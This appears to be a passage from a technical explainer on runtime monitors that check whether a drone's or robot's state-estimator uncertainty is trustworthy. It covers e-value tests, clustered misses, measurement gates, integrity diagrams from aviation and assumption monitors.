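Valentin describes the one-sided test as "effectively blind to bias", meaning that it would accept predictions that are wrong on average if their stated spread is right. This is true only of small biases. If the errors have the stated standard deviation but are all shifted by b standard deviations, the coverage of a 95% interval is

Φ(1.96 − b) − Φ(−1.96 − b)

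where Φ(z) is again the share of a standard Gaussian distribution below z.

| Bias, in standard deviations | Coverage of 95% intervals | Largest shortfall at any level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 92% | 6 points |
| 1 | 83% | 21 points |
| 2 | 48% | 57 points |

A bias of two standard deviations leaves more than half of the outcomes outside their intervals, and the test would detect it within a few dozen checks. A bias of half a standard deviation causes a shortfall of six points, which is slightly too small to detect with 365 checks. This is consistent with Valentin's results for the temperature forecasts, whose average was slightly off. A two-sided test for any departure from the stated distribution rejected the forecasts, but the one-sided test did not.

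The sensitivity to large biases is an advantage for a robot. Hard braking shifts all the predictions in one direction, and a test that was insensitive to this shift would not detect the main way the drone's intervals fail.

### The particle-filter experiment

Valentin also tested an e-value monitor on a simulated robot that estimated its position from its distances to known beacons. The robot used a particle filter, which represented its possible positions as a cloud of 500 points. The robot drifted steadily in one direction, but the filter's motion model did not include the drift.

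At each step, the monitor picked a random direction and checked whether the robot's real position along that direction lay inside the cloud's 90% interval. It then updated the evidence and raised an alarm if the evidence passed 20. Valentin ran 20 simulations of 500 steps at each of three drift levels.

| Drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | none |
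| Baseline | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

The monitor raised more alarms, and raised them earlier, as the drift increased. But even at the highest level it raised none in 11 of the 20 runs. This may be partly because the intervals stayed about wide enough despite the drift. In one trajectory that Valentin examined more closely, the cloud's 50% intervals contained 49% of the real positions. At the lowest drift the monitor raised no alarms in 20 runs, but this is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because a monitor with a true rate of 14% would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

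The experiment shows how an e-value monitor can respond to an error in the motion model. This monitor used ground truth at every step, and one that has only the filter's own estimates may respond differently.

### Clustered misses

All the error rates above for counts and single products of e-values assume that one miss does not make the next more likely. This assumption fails for the drone's monitor, which checks a one-second prediction every 0.02 s. Two successive predictions share 98% of the second they cover, so a movement that makes one miss will usually make the next miss too. For example, if the drone brakes from 4 m/s to a stop at 5 m/s², about 18 predictions in a row miss. An e-value monitor that treated these misses as independent would multiply its evidence by 4¹⁸, or nearly 70 billion, because of a single manoeuvre.

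Even a calibrated filter's misses come in clusters. One hundred consecutive comparisons span only two seconds of flight, so one unlucky movement can produce ten misses. The average share of misses is still 5%, but the count per hundred varies far more than the binomial formula predicts.

The simplest solution is to use only one prediction per second, because predictions that far apart cover periods that do not overlap. But this discards 98% of the comparisons, and the monitor could easily fail to detect the stop in the example, during which the misses last only about 0.36 s.

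Henzi and Ziegel's method uses all the comparisons. At 50 Hz, the monitor divides them into 50 series, each with one comparison per second. The first series contains comparisons 1, 51, 101 and so on, the second contains 2, 52, 102 and so on. The monitor multiplies the factors within each series and then averages the 50 products:

evidence = (product of series 1 + … + product of series 50) / 50

In the example, 18 series receive a factor of 4 and the other 32 a factor of 0.842. If all the products were 1 before the stop, the evidence rises only to about 2. If every comparison misses for three seconds, the evidence reaches 64.

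*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) extends the method from yes-or-no events to whole distributions and explains a remaining problem. The outcomes of the last 49 predictions are still unknown, but the latest readings already contain information about them. If the drone has just begun to brake, many of those predictions are likely to miss. An alarm that uses this information before the outcomes are known can exceed the permitted false-alarm rate. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) describes the same problem for economic forecasts made more than one period ahead.

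Arnold and colleagues give two corrections. The first divides the evidence by e × ln(h), where e is 2.718 and h is the number of series. For 50 series the divisor is 10.6, which raises the threshold from 20 to 213. The second assumes that any outcome still unknown will reduce the evidence as much as possible. Each series has at most one unknown outcome, and a hit would multiply its product by 0.842, so a threshold of 20/0.842, or 23.8, is enough. Arnold and colleagues warn that the second correction can be very strict if a single result can remove most of the evidence. A hit removes only 16% of the evidence in the drone's case, so the second correction is much better there.

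In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations of forecasts one to three steps ahead, e-values detected fewer real differences than a standard test, and the gap widened as the horizon grew. A monitor that combines the 50 series with a floor of 1 needs its own simulations, because neither guarantee automatically applies to the combination.

Dependence is probably a problem in the particle-filter experiment. Valentin argues that it isn't, because an e-value requires only that a calibrated filter has the same chance of a hit at every step, whatever the earlier results were, but that condition is unlikely to hold there. The monitor compared the particle cloud with ground truth, which the filter has no access to, so the filter can't fully correct an error that the monitor has just detected. Much of the error remains at the next step, so even a perfectly tuned filter will miss in clusters.

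Tiger and Heintz's comparison with a later estimate avoids this difficulty, because the difference between a prediction and the later estimate depends only on the innovations in between. In a correctly tuned Kalman filter, these innovations are independent of everything before them, so checks a full second apart are also independent.

Real data can still violate the assumptions in ways that no formula accounts for. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real forecast data through several e-detectors, and they raised an alarm in 135 of 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends publishing the number of alarms on clean data, along with a test of the actual software under conditions in which the hypothesis is true. For the drone, an engineer could simulate a full-length mission in which the motion matches Q exactly and count the alarms.

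## What a passed check does not prove

A low miss count is evidence about two outputs of the same filter, an old prediction and a newer estimate. To conclude from it that the drone can trust its current prediction, an engineer also has to accept three premises:

1. The later estimate is close to the true position.
2. Readings that disagree with the filter reach the estimate.
3. The motion to come resembles the motion already checked.

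Each of these can be false while the check keeps passing.

### A bias shared by prediction and estimate

Suppose the position sensor always reads 3 m too far east. The stored prediction then starts 3 m too far east, and the estimate one second later is also 3 m too far east. The bias cancels when the monitor subtracts one from the other, so the check passes as it would without the bias.

The safety rule has no such protection. Suppose the simulated drone is hovering 1 m outside the western edge of its permitted area, but its estimated position is 2 m inside. The filter gives it a 95.6% probability of being inside one second later, so the rule is satisfied. A 3 m bias is realistic, since the real M100 had a vertical drift of two to three metres.

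A bias in the readings causes misses only when it changes abruptly. If the readings suddenly jump by 3 m, all 50 predictions made in the previous second miss. The jump also adds 27 m/s to the velocity estimate, which takes about a quarter of a second to recover, so another 13 predictions miss. After 1.26 seconds the check passes again, although the bias remains. A monitor that counts one comparison per second would register one or two misses, too few for an alarm under any of the tests in the previous section. A bias that grows by 5 cm per second reaches 3 m after a minute but causes no misses, because it never shifts a one-second comparison by more than 5 cm.

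The filter's stated uncertainty doesn't reveal the problem either. In *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*, Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026) flew a drone whose estimator, RoVIO, combines a camera with an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures acceleration and rotation. They provoked failures by moving the drone fast, which blurred the images, and by flying it towards featureless surfaces. On two of the three axes, the real error exceeded three of the estimator's stated standard deviations about 60 and 120 seconds into the flight. One reason they give is that these estimators also estimate the IMU's biases. When the model is wrong, the estimator can adjust its bias estimates so that its predictions match its readings again, although the estimated position is wrong.

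In defence of the check, it tests the motion model and the noise settings, and a constant bias does not change whether those are correct. An engineer can also allow for the bias separately, but has to know the largest possible bias from a source outside the filter. With a limit of 3 m, the half-width of the drone's interval grows from 2.30 m to 5.30 m, and a hovering drone has to stay 4.9 m from the boundary instead of 1.9 m.

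### Readings that never reach the estimate

Many filters have a gate, a rule that discards readings too far from the filter's prediction. The usual gate discards a reading if its NIS exceeds a threshold, τ. A 95% gate accepts 95% of readings when the filter's settings are right.

The readings that pass are closer to the predictions than the full set. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* calculates by how much. The innovations that pass have a variance of γ times the nominal one, with

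γ = (average NIS of the accepted readings) / m

where m is the number of quantities that the sensor measures. For two quantities and a gate that accepts a share G of the readings, this becomes

τ = −2 ln(1 − G)

γ = 1 + (1 − G) ln(1 − G) / G

| Gate | Threshold τ | Variance of accepted innovations | Average accepted NIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.61 | 74% of nominal | 1.49 |
| 95% | 5.99 | 84% of nominal | 1.69 |
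| 99% | 9.21 | 95% of nominal | 1.91 |

A correct filter's NIS averages 2 without a gate, but less behind a 95% gate, which discards the largest values. A monitor that still compares the average with 2 will therefore flag a correct filter as too cautious, and it can pass an overconfident one. For example, if the innovations have 1.4 times the stated variance, the accepted ones have an average NIS of almost exactly 2. The error is still detectable from the share of discarded readings, which rises from 5% to about 12%.

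The same mistake can spoil automatic tuning. In the paper's 1,200 simulated tracking runs, a program adjusted R until the average NIS of the accepted readings matched the textbook value. It settled on 0.80 times the correct R. A smaller R also narrows the gate, so the filter discarded 9% of the readings. When the program divided each NIS by γ first, it settled on 1.04 times the correct R. The NEES, which should average 4 in this problem, was 4.96 without the correction and 4.40 with it, so correcting the NIS did not fully repair the stated uncertainty.

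The effect is stronger when a tracker has several candidate readings and uses the one nearest to its prediction. The average NIS of the chosen reading is 0.91 with two independent candidates inside a 95% gate, and 0.38 with five.

On the simulated drone, a 95% gate would discard readings more than 5.7 cm from the expected position. Readings during ordinary braking would pass, since even at 6.9 m/s² each is only about 1.5 cm from the expected position. But if the drone flies into a net at 5 m/s and stops dead, the next reading is 10 cm away, and the gate discards it. The gate widens as the filter's uncertainty grows, but the expected position moves away from the stopped drone faster, so more than five seconds pass before the gate accepts a reading.

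During that time the filter extrapolates its old velocity, just as it does when the sensor fails, so the check again takes about 1.1 seconds to fail, compared with 0.46 seconds without the gate. If other sensors keep the filter's stated uncertainty small, the check may never fail.

A gate of this kind contributed to the loss of a lunar lander. On 26 April 2023, ispace tried to land its HAKUTO-R spacecraft on the Moon. According to ispace (2023), the lander's measured altitude rose sharply as it passed over a crater rim, a cliff about 3 km high. The reading was correct, but it differed from the lander's own estimate by more than the software allowed, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and rejected its altitude data from then on.

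The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned, when its estimated altitude was zero, but it was about 5 km up. It continued to descend slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell. Comparing old altitude predictions with the current estimate would probably have shown good agreement, because the altimeter no longer influenced either of them.

ispace had included the filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter broke. It had also changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021, and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route. Schiaparelli's software made the opposite choice and kept using its radar, but that lander crashed too. A disagreement alone does not show which side is wrong.

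It is usually better to keep the gate and have the monitor compare earlier predictions with every reading, including those the gate discards, and count the rejections. Without the gate, a single faulty reading can do great damage, as the 27 m/s velocity error above shows. The expected number of rejections can be higher than the gate's nominal rate implies. In the tracking simulation, a correctly tuned filter behind a 95% gate discarded 6.4% of readings, not 5%, probably because each rejection makes the next prediction less accurate.

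### A verdict on the past

The monitor checks the prediction for the second that has just ended, while the safety rule uses the prediction for the second that has just begun. These periods do not overlap, so a pass is relevant to the current prediction only if the drone continues to move in a similar way.

If the drone passes 600 independent checks without a miss and keeps flying in the same way, an engineer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.5%. But if all 600 checks took place at a steady speed, they provide no evidence that the intervals are wide enough during braking.

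Engineers met the same problem when they had to prove the safety of the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which corrects GPS signals for aircraft over North America. *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012) explains that past errors are a weak guide to future ones because their distribution changes over time. It illustrates this with 2,900 simulated errors with a variance of 1 and 100 with a variance of 4. The mixture is hard to recognise in a graph of all 3,000. An interval of ±1.96 would contain about 94% of them, close to a 95% target, but only 67% of the 100 with the higher variance.

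WAAS has to meet its safety requirement on every approach to a runway, not just on average. Its designers may average over a dangerous condition only if it is rare, unpredictable and unobservable. Storms in the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the atmosphere that delays GPS signals, are certain to happen, so the system must be safe during a storm, except in the short period before the storm is detected.

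By that standard, the drone's intervals have to be wide enough when braking is considered on its own. Its controller plans the braking in advance, so the manoeuvre is predictable and observable.

Like any other method, the formula cannot check a prediction until the predicted time arrives. An engineer can make past results more relevant by keeping a separate record for each manoeuvre. The 104 standard movements in Tiger and Heintz's later work would suit this. Before the drone starts a movement, the software could look up how often predictions missed during earlier flights of the same movement. At one check per second, collecting 100 checks for each movement would take just under three hours of flight if the drone spent equal time on all 104. A gust of wind or a new payload could still make the next flight differ from the recorded ones.

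### A second sensor

A second position sensor can reveal a bias that the filter's own outputs share. Suppose the two sensors have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.5 m and 1 m. The difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 1.12 m and should stay below 2.19 m in 95% of comparisons. A 3 m bias in one sensor pushes the difference over this limit 76% of the time. If the monitor averages four independent pairs of readings and halves the limit, it detects the bias almost every time.

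In *Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues built such a cross-check for a simulated factory where people walk among robot arms. Every 20 ms, a radio system locates the tag each person wears, and every 200 ms, a camera system locates the same people. The monitor accepts a position only if the two systems have agreed to within 5 cm for the last half second. If they disagree, it takes the last position on which they agreed and assumes the person has since moved at top speed in the most dangerous direction. The software stops any robot whose safety zone the person could have reached.

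The monitor was calibrated on 1,000 simulated samples. The test checked that whenever the sensors agree to within 0.05 m, the measured position has been within 0.8 m of the true one, which is 16 times the permitted disagreement. This property held with a margin of about 10 cm. The guarantee is presumably 95%, because the paper uses one symbol, set to 0.05, for both the tolerance in metres and the permitted failure probability. However, the simulated radio errors were Gaussian noise around the true position, so the experiment did not test a constant bias in the radio system.

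The second sensor may be too slow or too noisy to replace the first. Yan, Kashima and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic*, for a system that tracks drones near no-fly zones. The main sensor reports five times a second with noise of 6 mm, but an attacker can add a bias of up to 18 mm. A protected sensor reports only once a second, with noise of 12 mm.

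An ordinary test of the innovations cannot determine whether the main sensor is biased. The monitor observes only the sum of the normal innovation and the bias, and this sum can be small because the two partly cancel. Yan and colleagues therefore use only the protected sensor to update the filter from one step to the next. For each reading from the main sensor, the monitor considers every bias that is physically possible and consistent with the innovation, and reports the highest probability of intrusion that any of them would give.

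In simulations, a monitor that accounted for biases only after an alarm understated the risk in 28% of the cases without an alarm, compared with 0.0055% for a monitor that always accounted for them. These figures include understatements of any size. In a separate test that counted only understatements of more than one percentage point, the rate was 2.2% for the first monitor and zero for the second, which overstated the risk by about four percentage points on average.

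When only protected readings updated the filter, the monitor's 99.5% region for the bias contained the true value in at least 99.1% of cases. That figure fell to 53% in the hardest test when the biased readings also updated the filter.

Both designs assume that their sensors fail in different ways. Walter and colleagues give a counterexample from satellite navigation. A distorted satellite signal causes an error that depends on the receiver's design, so identical receivers across a network would all have the same distance error, and comparing them would not reveal it.

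### Protection levels and alert limits

Aviation has a standard way of comparing stated uncertainty with real error. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines the main terms:

- The protection level is a bound on the position error, calculated so that the real error exceeds it with no more than a very small, specified probability.
- The alert limit is the largest error that the operation can tolerate.
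- The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the start of a problem and the warning.

A pilot cannot know the actual error during a flight, so the decision whether to use the system depends on the protection level. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system is unavailable for that approach, even if the actual error is tiny.

WAAS must keep the probability of an error beyond the protection level to about one in ten million per approach. If the errors are Gaussian, the interval must extend 5.33 standard deviations on either side instead of 1.96. The same requirement would widen the simulated drone's interval from 2.30 m to 6.2 m.

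Engineers test protection levels where they know the true position, such as at surveyed antennas. They plot the results in a Stanford diagram, with the real error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. Points above the diagonal are cases where the bound held. The table gives examples for an alert limit of 50 m.

| Real error | Protection level | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
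| 2 m | 25 m | normal operation |
| 2 m | 60 m | system unavailable |
| 30 m | 25 m | misleading information |
| 55 m | 25 m | hazardously misleading information |

Sources define "hazardously misleading information" differently. Navipedia uses the term only if the error exceeds the alert limit, whereas the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) counts any error above the protection level that WAAS fails to correct within 6.2 seconds.

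The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) covers the last three months of 2025. Across sites in the contiguous United States, the 95th percentile of vertical error ranged from 0.8 to 1.7 m, while the 99th percentile of the protection level ranged from 20 to 31 m. Even in the worst case at any site, the protection level was almost three times the largest error. The FAA has recorded no hazardously misleading event since WAAS became available to the public in August 2000.

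The same diagram for the simulated drone would plot the interval's half-width against the real one-second error. All the points would lie on a horizontal line at 2.30 m, because once the filter has settled, its uncertainty estimate stays the same whatever the drone is doing. A WAAS protection level, by contrast, grows when the satellites are badly placed or the ionosphere is disturbed.

A diagram in which no error exceeds its protection level still does not prove safety. Walter and colleagues describe a receiver that uses eight satellites, one of which has a 25 m error in its measured distance. The other satellites mask most of this error, so the vertical error is only about 4 m, well within the protection level of 33.3 m. If the receiver loses one particular satellite near the horizon, the same fault causes a vertical error of 50 m, while the protection level rises only to 48.6 m. This sensitivity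 was typical, since all but two of the 3,726 satellite arrangements they examined had a subset in which the influence of some satellite changed by more than 40%.

*The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram* (Tossaint, Samson and colleagues, 2006) therefore plots every combination of four or more satellites. On one day of data from a European test system, the ordinary diagram showed no misleading information, but the extended one showed a huge number of unsafe combinations. Processing a day of data with 17 million combinations took about one extra minute on a PC of the time. For a robot with several sensors, the equivalent would be to rerun the filter on recorded flights, leaving out each sensor in turn, and check whether the intervals still contain the true position.

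### Failure in the frequency content of the estimates

A robot often has neither a second position sensor nor a surveyed reference. In August 2026 Lanegger and colleagues proposed a test that needs only the estimator's own velocity output. It applies to estimators that combine an IMU with another sensor, such as a camera. When the two sensors disagree, the velocity estimate tends to jump back and forth. These jumps are faster than most of the robot's real movements, which are below about 3 Hz.

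The monitor adds up the variation above a cut-off frequency in the last second of velocity estimates and reports a failure if the total exceeds a threshold.

One test used 23 minutes of outdoor flight with three estimators running on one drone. There was no ground truth, so the fault labels were based on agreement between the estimators. If two agreed on the velocity to within 0.2 m/s and the third differed from both by more than that, the third was labelled faulty. When several failed at once, the data were labelled by hand. This gave about 17 minutes of healthy estimates and 1.5 minutes of faulty ones.

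| Estimator (sensor used with the IMU) | Cut-off | Faulty estimates detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLIO (lidar) | 25 Hz | 58% | 84% |
| RoVIO (camera) | 10 Hz | 60% | 71% |
| RIO (radar) | 25 Hz | 51% | 61% |
| All three, same settings | 4 Hz | 50% | 78% |

Engineers rarely have recordings of failures to help them choose these settings. Lanegger and colleagues also used only healthy flights, setting the threshold so that 1.5% of healthy estimates exceeded it. For the lidar estimator, this threshold detected 57% of faulty estimates, and 86% of the alarms were correct. The 86% figure depends on how common failures are. If the estimator were faulty only 1% of the time, only about 28% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

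The healthy flights were also slow, averaging 0.14 m/s, and fast flight adds high-frequency variation even when the estimates are good. A threshold set from these recordings could therefore cause more false alarms on a faster drone.

The method is weakest against smooth errors. With its threshold set from healthy flights, it detected only 45% of the camera estimator's failures, probably because that estimator tends to drift gradually. A constant 3 m bias in position leaves the velocity estimate unchanged, so this monitor would miss it, as the prediction check does.

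## Finding which assumption has failed

A count of misses can show that a filter's intervals are too narrow, but not why, and the repair depends on the cause.

### Three explanations for a violation

Tiger and Heintz give three possible explanations when the prediction check fails:

- The filter understates its uncertainty, because its process noise does not cover all the motion that the controller may command.
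- The controller moves the drone more sharply than it should.
- An outside force, such as wind, affects the drone more than the controller can compensate for.

A monitor that uses only position data could not distinguish the hard manoeuvres in flights C2 and C5 from a strong gust, because both accelerate the drone. Tiger and Heintz concede that it "might be impossible to conclude which one" is responsible.

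Whether the filter or the controller is at fault depends partly on the acceleration limit in the specification. Suppose the drone brakes at 5 m/s², above the 3.8 m/s² that the filter's intervals cover, and its position falls outside the predicted interval. The filter is at fault if the specification permits 6.9 m/s², the acceleration from a 35° tilt, but the controller is at fault if it permits only 3 m/s². Without a written limit, an engineer can say only that the filter and the controller do not match.

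Tiger and Heintz still recommend the check, because safety requires the filter, the controller and the surroundings to be consistent with one another. But passing it does not show that each one is correct. If the specification permits 2 m/s² and a faulty controller accelerates at 3.5 m/s², the interval is wide enough that the check does not detect the fault.

A few extra signals can separate the explanations:

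| To separate | Extra signal | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| filter from controller | the controller's commands and a written acceleration limit | Commands above the limit point to the controller. If they stay below it, the process noise is too small. |
| controller from outside force | the commands and the acceleration that followed | If the drone did what the controller commanded, the controller caused the motion. If not, something else did. |
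| filter from outside force | the drone's tilt and its acceleration | A level drone that accelerates sideways points to an outside force. If the tilt explains the acceleration, the filter should have allowed for it. |

A drone that holds its height at a tilt of 20° should accelerate at about 3.6 m/s², minus the effect of air resistance. At a steady speed, it tilts just enough to balance that resistance and does not accelerate, so comparing expected with measured acceleration requires an estimate of drag. A weak motor or a heavier payload can be mistaken for wind because it also changes how the drone responds to commands. A jump in the position readings can also be mistaken for wind, but an accelerometer registers a real push and not a faulty position reading.

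Causes can also act in sequence. A gust may push the drone off its path without causing a miss, and the controller may then correct so sharply that the predictions fail. At the moment of the miss, the commands exceed the limit, which points to the controller, although the wind came first. The monitor therefore has to keep data from the seconds before the miss.

### Checking commands and motion separately

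Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, generate monitors from a mathematical proof. An engineer first models the controller and the physics, and proves that every run of the model is safe. Software then derives two kinds of monitor. A control monitor checks each command before it takes effect, and raises an alarm if the modelled controller could not have issued it. A model monitor checks the resulting motion, and raises an alarm if the modelled physics could not have produced it.

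On the drone, an alarm from the control monitor would suggest a problem with the controller. If only the model monitor raised an alarm, the likely cause would be an outside force or a damaged motor. If neither monitor raised an alarm but the predictions kept missing, the most likely cause would be the filter's noise settings.

Sensor error complicates the model monitor because the true values are unknown. Mitsch and Platzer assume that each reading lies within a known distance Δ of the true value. The monitor accepts two successive readings if, under the model, some value within Δ of the first could lead to a value within Δ of the second.

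In one of the paper's examples, an aircraft measures the speed of another aircraft, which the model assumes to be constant. If Δ is 0.1, two correct readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2. A monitor that compares only consecutive readings therefore accepts any change of up to 0.2 per step, so a slow drift can continue indefinitely without raising an alarm. In the paper's illustration, the monitor accepts two drifting readings and raises an alarm only at the third, which jumps too far in a single step.

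The remedy is to keep a running range of speeds that are consistent with every reading so far. Suppose the readings rise by 0.08 at each step:

| Reading | Speeds consistent with this reading | Speeds consistent with all readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.58 | 0.48 to 0.68 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| 0.74 | 0.64 to 0.84 | none |

The monitor raises an alarm at the fourth reading, although no step came close to 0.2. The computer has to store only the two ends of the range, not the whole history.

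The drone's prediction check also misses slow drift, but a running range would not easily solve this. It works in the example because speed is constant in the model, whereas a drone's speed can change. If the drone's position readings drift by 5 cm per second, it appears to be flying slowly, and the monitor needs an independent measurement of velocity to distinguish drift from motion. The proofs also assume that the sensors stay within Δ, so they give no guarantee if a sensor fails.

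Mitsch and Platzer tested several of their monitors in simulations with random disturbances. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With sensor error, 94% of the steps that a water-tank monitor accepted were actually normal, as were all of the steps that a train-controller monitor accepted.

A comparison of command and motion can also be much simpler. *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (Betzer, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot. The monitor subtracts the robot's actual speed over the ground from its wheel speed. A large difference means that the wheels are slipping or the robot is stuck.

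The monitor needs a measurement of actual speed that does not depend on the wheels. Gmapping, a common mapping program, uses wheel rotation to estimate position, and it reported movement when the wheels slipped and the robot stood still. Betzer and colleagues therefore used Hector, which relies only on lidar, a laser distance sensor. The prediction check would have the same problem if the robot's position came from its wheels. The predicted and estimated positions would both move forward at wheel speed, and the check would pass while the robot was stuck.

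The test course was a yoga mat with objects underneath. With its default navigation, the robot got stuck on a small hump after about 100 seconds, came free at around 250 seconds, and then got stuck again until the end. When the monitor could also adjust the robot's speed, the robot got over the obstacles. The mean squared difference between the two speeds fell by 41%, from 0.0017 to 0.0010, which corresponds to a 23% reduction in the typical difference. The correction helped in this one comparison, which did not measure how often the monitor would raise false alarms or miss a slip.

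The printed condition also limits only how far wheel speed may exceed actual speed, so a robot that slides downhill faster than its wheels turn would still satisfy it. Limiting the absolute difference between the two speeds would catch both cases.

### Checking the noise levels

A monitor can also test whether sensor noise is as large as the engineers assumed. *Uncertainty quantification and runtime monitoring using environment-aware digital twins*, by Woodcock, Gomes and colleagues, presents such a monitor for a simulated farm vehicle. A digital twin is a simulation that receives data from a physical system and predicts how it should behave.

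The vehicle follows a straight line at 1 m/s and corrects its steering ten times a second. The simulation adds random noise to the vehicle's measured position and heading and to its speed and steering. Woodcock and colleagues recorded how far and for how long the vehicle strayed beyond a limit of 0.1 m in 10,000 simulated runs. They kept only the largest and the longest departure from each run, because departures within a run depend on one another.

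During operation, the monitor calculates a moving standard deviation for each sensor and control signal and compares it with the noise in the simulation. If the two differ too much, it warns that the simulation results no longer apply. It also compares the vehicle's actual departures with the simulated ones, and if they do not match, it warns that the vehicle is unsafe. If only the departures differ, the cause is probably something other than noise.

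Woodcock and colleagues do not define "too different" or report any test of how well the monitor detects a change. Sampling error allows a partial estimate. If the true standard deviation is 0.1 m, the value calculated from 50 independent readings, or five seconds of data, will lie between 0.080 and 0.120 m about 95% of the time. That much data would usually reveal noise that is 50% too large, but not noise that is 10% too large.

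The method works best when the true signal hardly changes. Over one second, the position readings of a drone flying at 1 m/s have a standard deviation of 0.29 m, even with a perfect sensor. The drone's monitor could test the innovations instead, as the NIS does, but a mismatch would not show whether Q or R is wrong.

Woodcock and colleagues also describe a useful signal of wear, the motors' current and speed measured together. Engineers tune a vehicle's wheel controllers for a certain amount of friction, which changes as the parts wear or the temperature changes. A monitor can detect this change from the signal, perhaps before the vehicle leaves its path. The alarm threshold has to allow for noise in the current measurements.

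### Comparing the robot with a model of normal behaviour

The learned monitor in *Enhancing Lattice-based Motion Planning with Introspective Learning and Reasoning* compares the drone's flight with its own recorded flights instead of with its plan. For each of the 104 standard movements, the software fits smooth curves to several recorded flights with different movements before and after it. It then combines the curves into an average path with a variance at each moment.

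Even normal flights differed from the planned path by 0.149 m on average, but from the learned path by only 0.055 m, so a monitor that compared the drone with its plan would need a wider margin.

The monitor estimates how often the drone leaves a region that should contain it 99.9% of the time. It starts from a prior belief, equivalent to 1,000 observations, that the drone is outside 0.1% of the time. It raises an alarm when the last second of data makes it 99.9% certain that the true rate is higher. At 50 readings a second, this takes five readings outside the region. (The paper also prints the permitted rate as 0.01%, for which two would be enough.)

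On 884 normal flights that the software had not learned from, the monitor raised 141 false alarms (16%). A simpler rule that allowed no departures raised 173 (20%). The improvement is small, probably because departures come in clusters, as the prediction check's misses do. The calculation treats departures as independent. According to the paper, dropping that assumption should reduce false alarms.

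The monitor also detected all 91,052 abnormal cases. That number equals 884 × 103, so the test apparently compared each normal flight with the learned models of the 103 other movements. Detecting that a drone is making the wrong movement is much easier than detecting a gust or a worn motor during the right one, so this result doesn't show that the monitor can detect those problems.

Wind, a weak motor and a faulty position estimate can all take the drone outside the learned region, so an alarm from this monitor does not identify the cause. The paper suggests learning separate models for windy and calm conditions. If the windy model fitted a flight better than the calm one, that would be evidence of wind.

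Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, provide a way to compare two models during operation. By alignment they mean agreement between a model's predictions and a system's behaviour. At each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state, and the monitor scores these probabilities once the next state is known. One option is the Brier score:

score = sum over all states of (predicted probability − outcome)²

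The score is the sum of the squared differences between each state's predicted probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the state that occurred and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability that a robot's next move will succeed. A success scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and a failure scores 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. The average score is 0.18 if 90% of moves succeed, as predicted, and 0.50 if only 70% do.

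The monitor reports an interval for the expected average score. The engineer chooses the probability that this interval is correct at every step of the run, so frequent checking does not invalidate it.

But a single score is hard to interpret. A perfect model of a fair coin also scores 0.50, because the coin is unpredictable. Henzinger and colleagues therefore added a monitor that estimates the difference in score between two models. They tested it on eight standard benchmark systems by comparing deliberately altered models with the true one. When the alteration was severe, the monitor identified the better model after 29 to 52 steps on average. When it was mild, this took 71 to 105 steps on five systems, and the result was still inconclusive after 1,000 steps on the other three.

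Another version gives more weight to states that matter for safety, which for a drone could be positions near the boundary of its permitted area. The method requires a fully observable state, but a drone's true position is not fully observable. The tests used systems with a finite number of states.

An average score can also hide systematic errors, as Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*. Their running example is a robot that moves left or right along a line. The model gives each move a 75% chance of success, but a wind from the left makes 95% of moves to the right succeed and only 55% of moves to the left. If the robot moves equally often in both directions, 75% of all moves succeed, so the average Brier score is 0.375, the same as without wind.

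A monitor that takes direction into account can detect the wind. Kurečka and colleagues use e-values, the betting method described earlier, and let the bets depend on features such as the robot's location. They also test a range of models, because a model learned from data is never exactly right and a monitor that tested only that model would almost certainly raise an alarm eventually.

In the example, the range covers success rates from 65% to 85%. One permitted bet on moves to the right multiplies the evidence by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure. Even at 85%, the top of the range, the average factor is 0.995, so the evidence does not grow on average if the model is right. In the wind, the evidence would typically reach 20 after about 67 moves to the right. In experiments with 23 environments, monitors that used such features left significantly fewer mismatches undetected.

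### Assumption monitors and the prediction check

An assumption monitor can raise an alarm before any interval fails. When the drone brakes at 6.9 m/s², the prediction check takes 0.82 s to fail. A monitor that compares commands with a limit of 3.8 m/s² can raise an alarm as soon as the controller issues the braking command. It could do so earlier, because this controller plans its commands in advance.

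The same monitor would raise an alarm if the drone braked this hard from 2 m/s. The drone would stop in 0.29 s without leaving its prediction intervals, so the intervals would be wide enough even though the assumption had failed.

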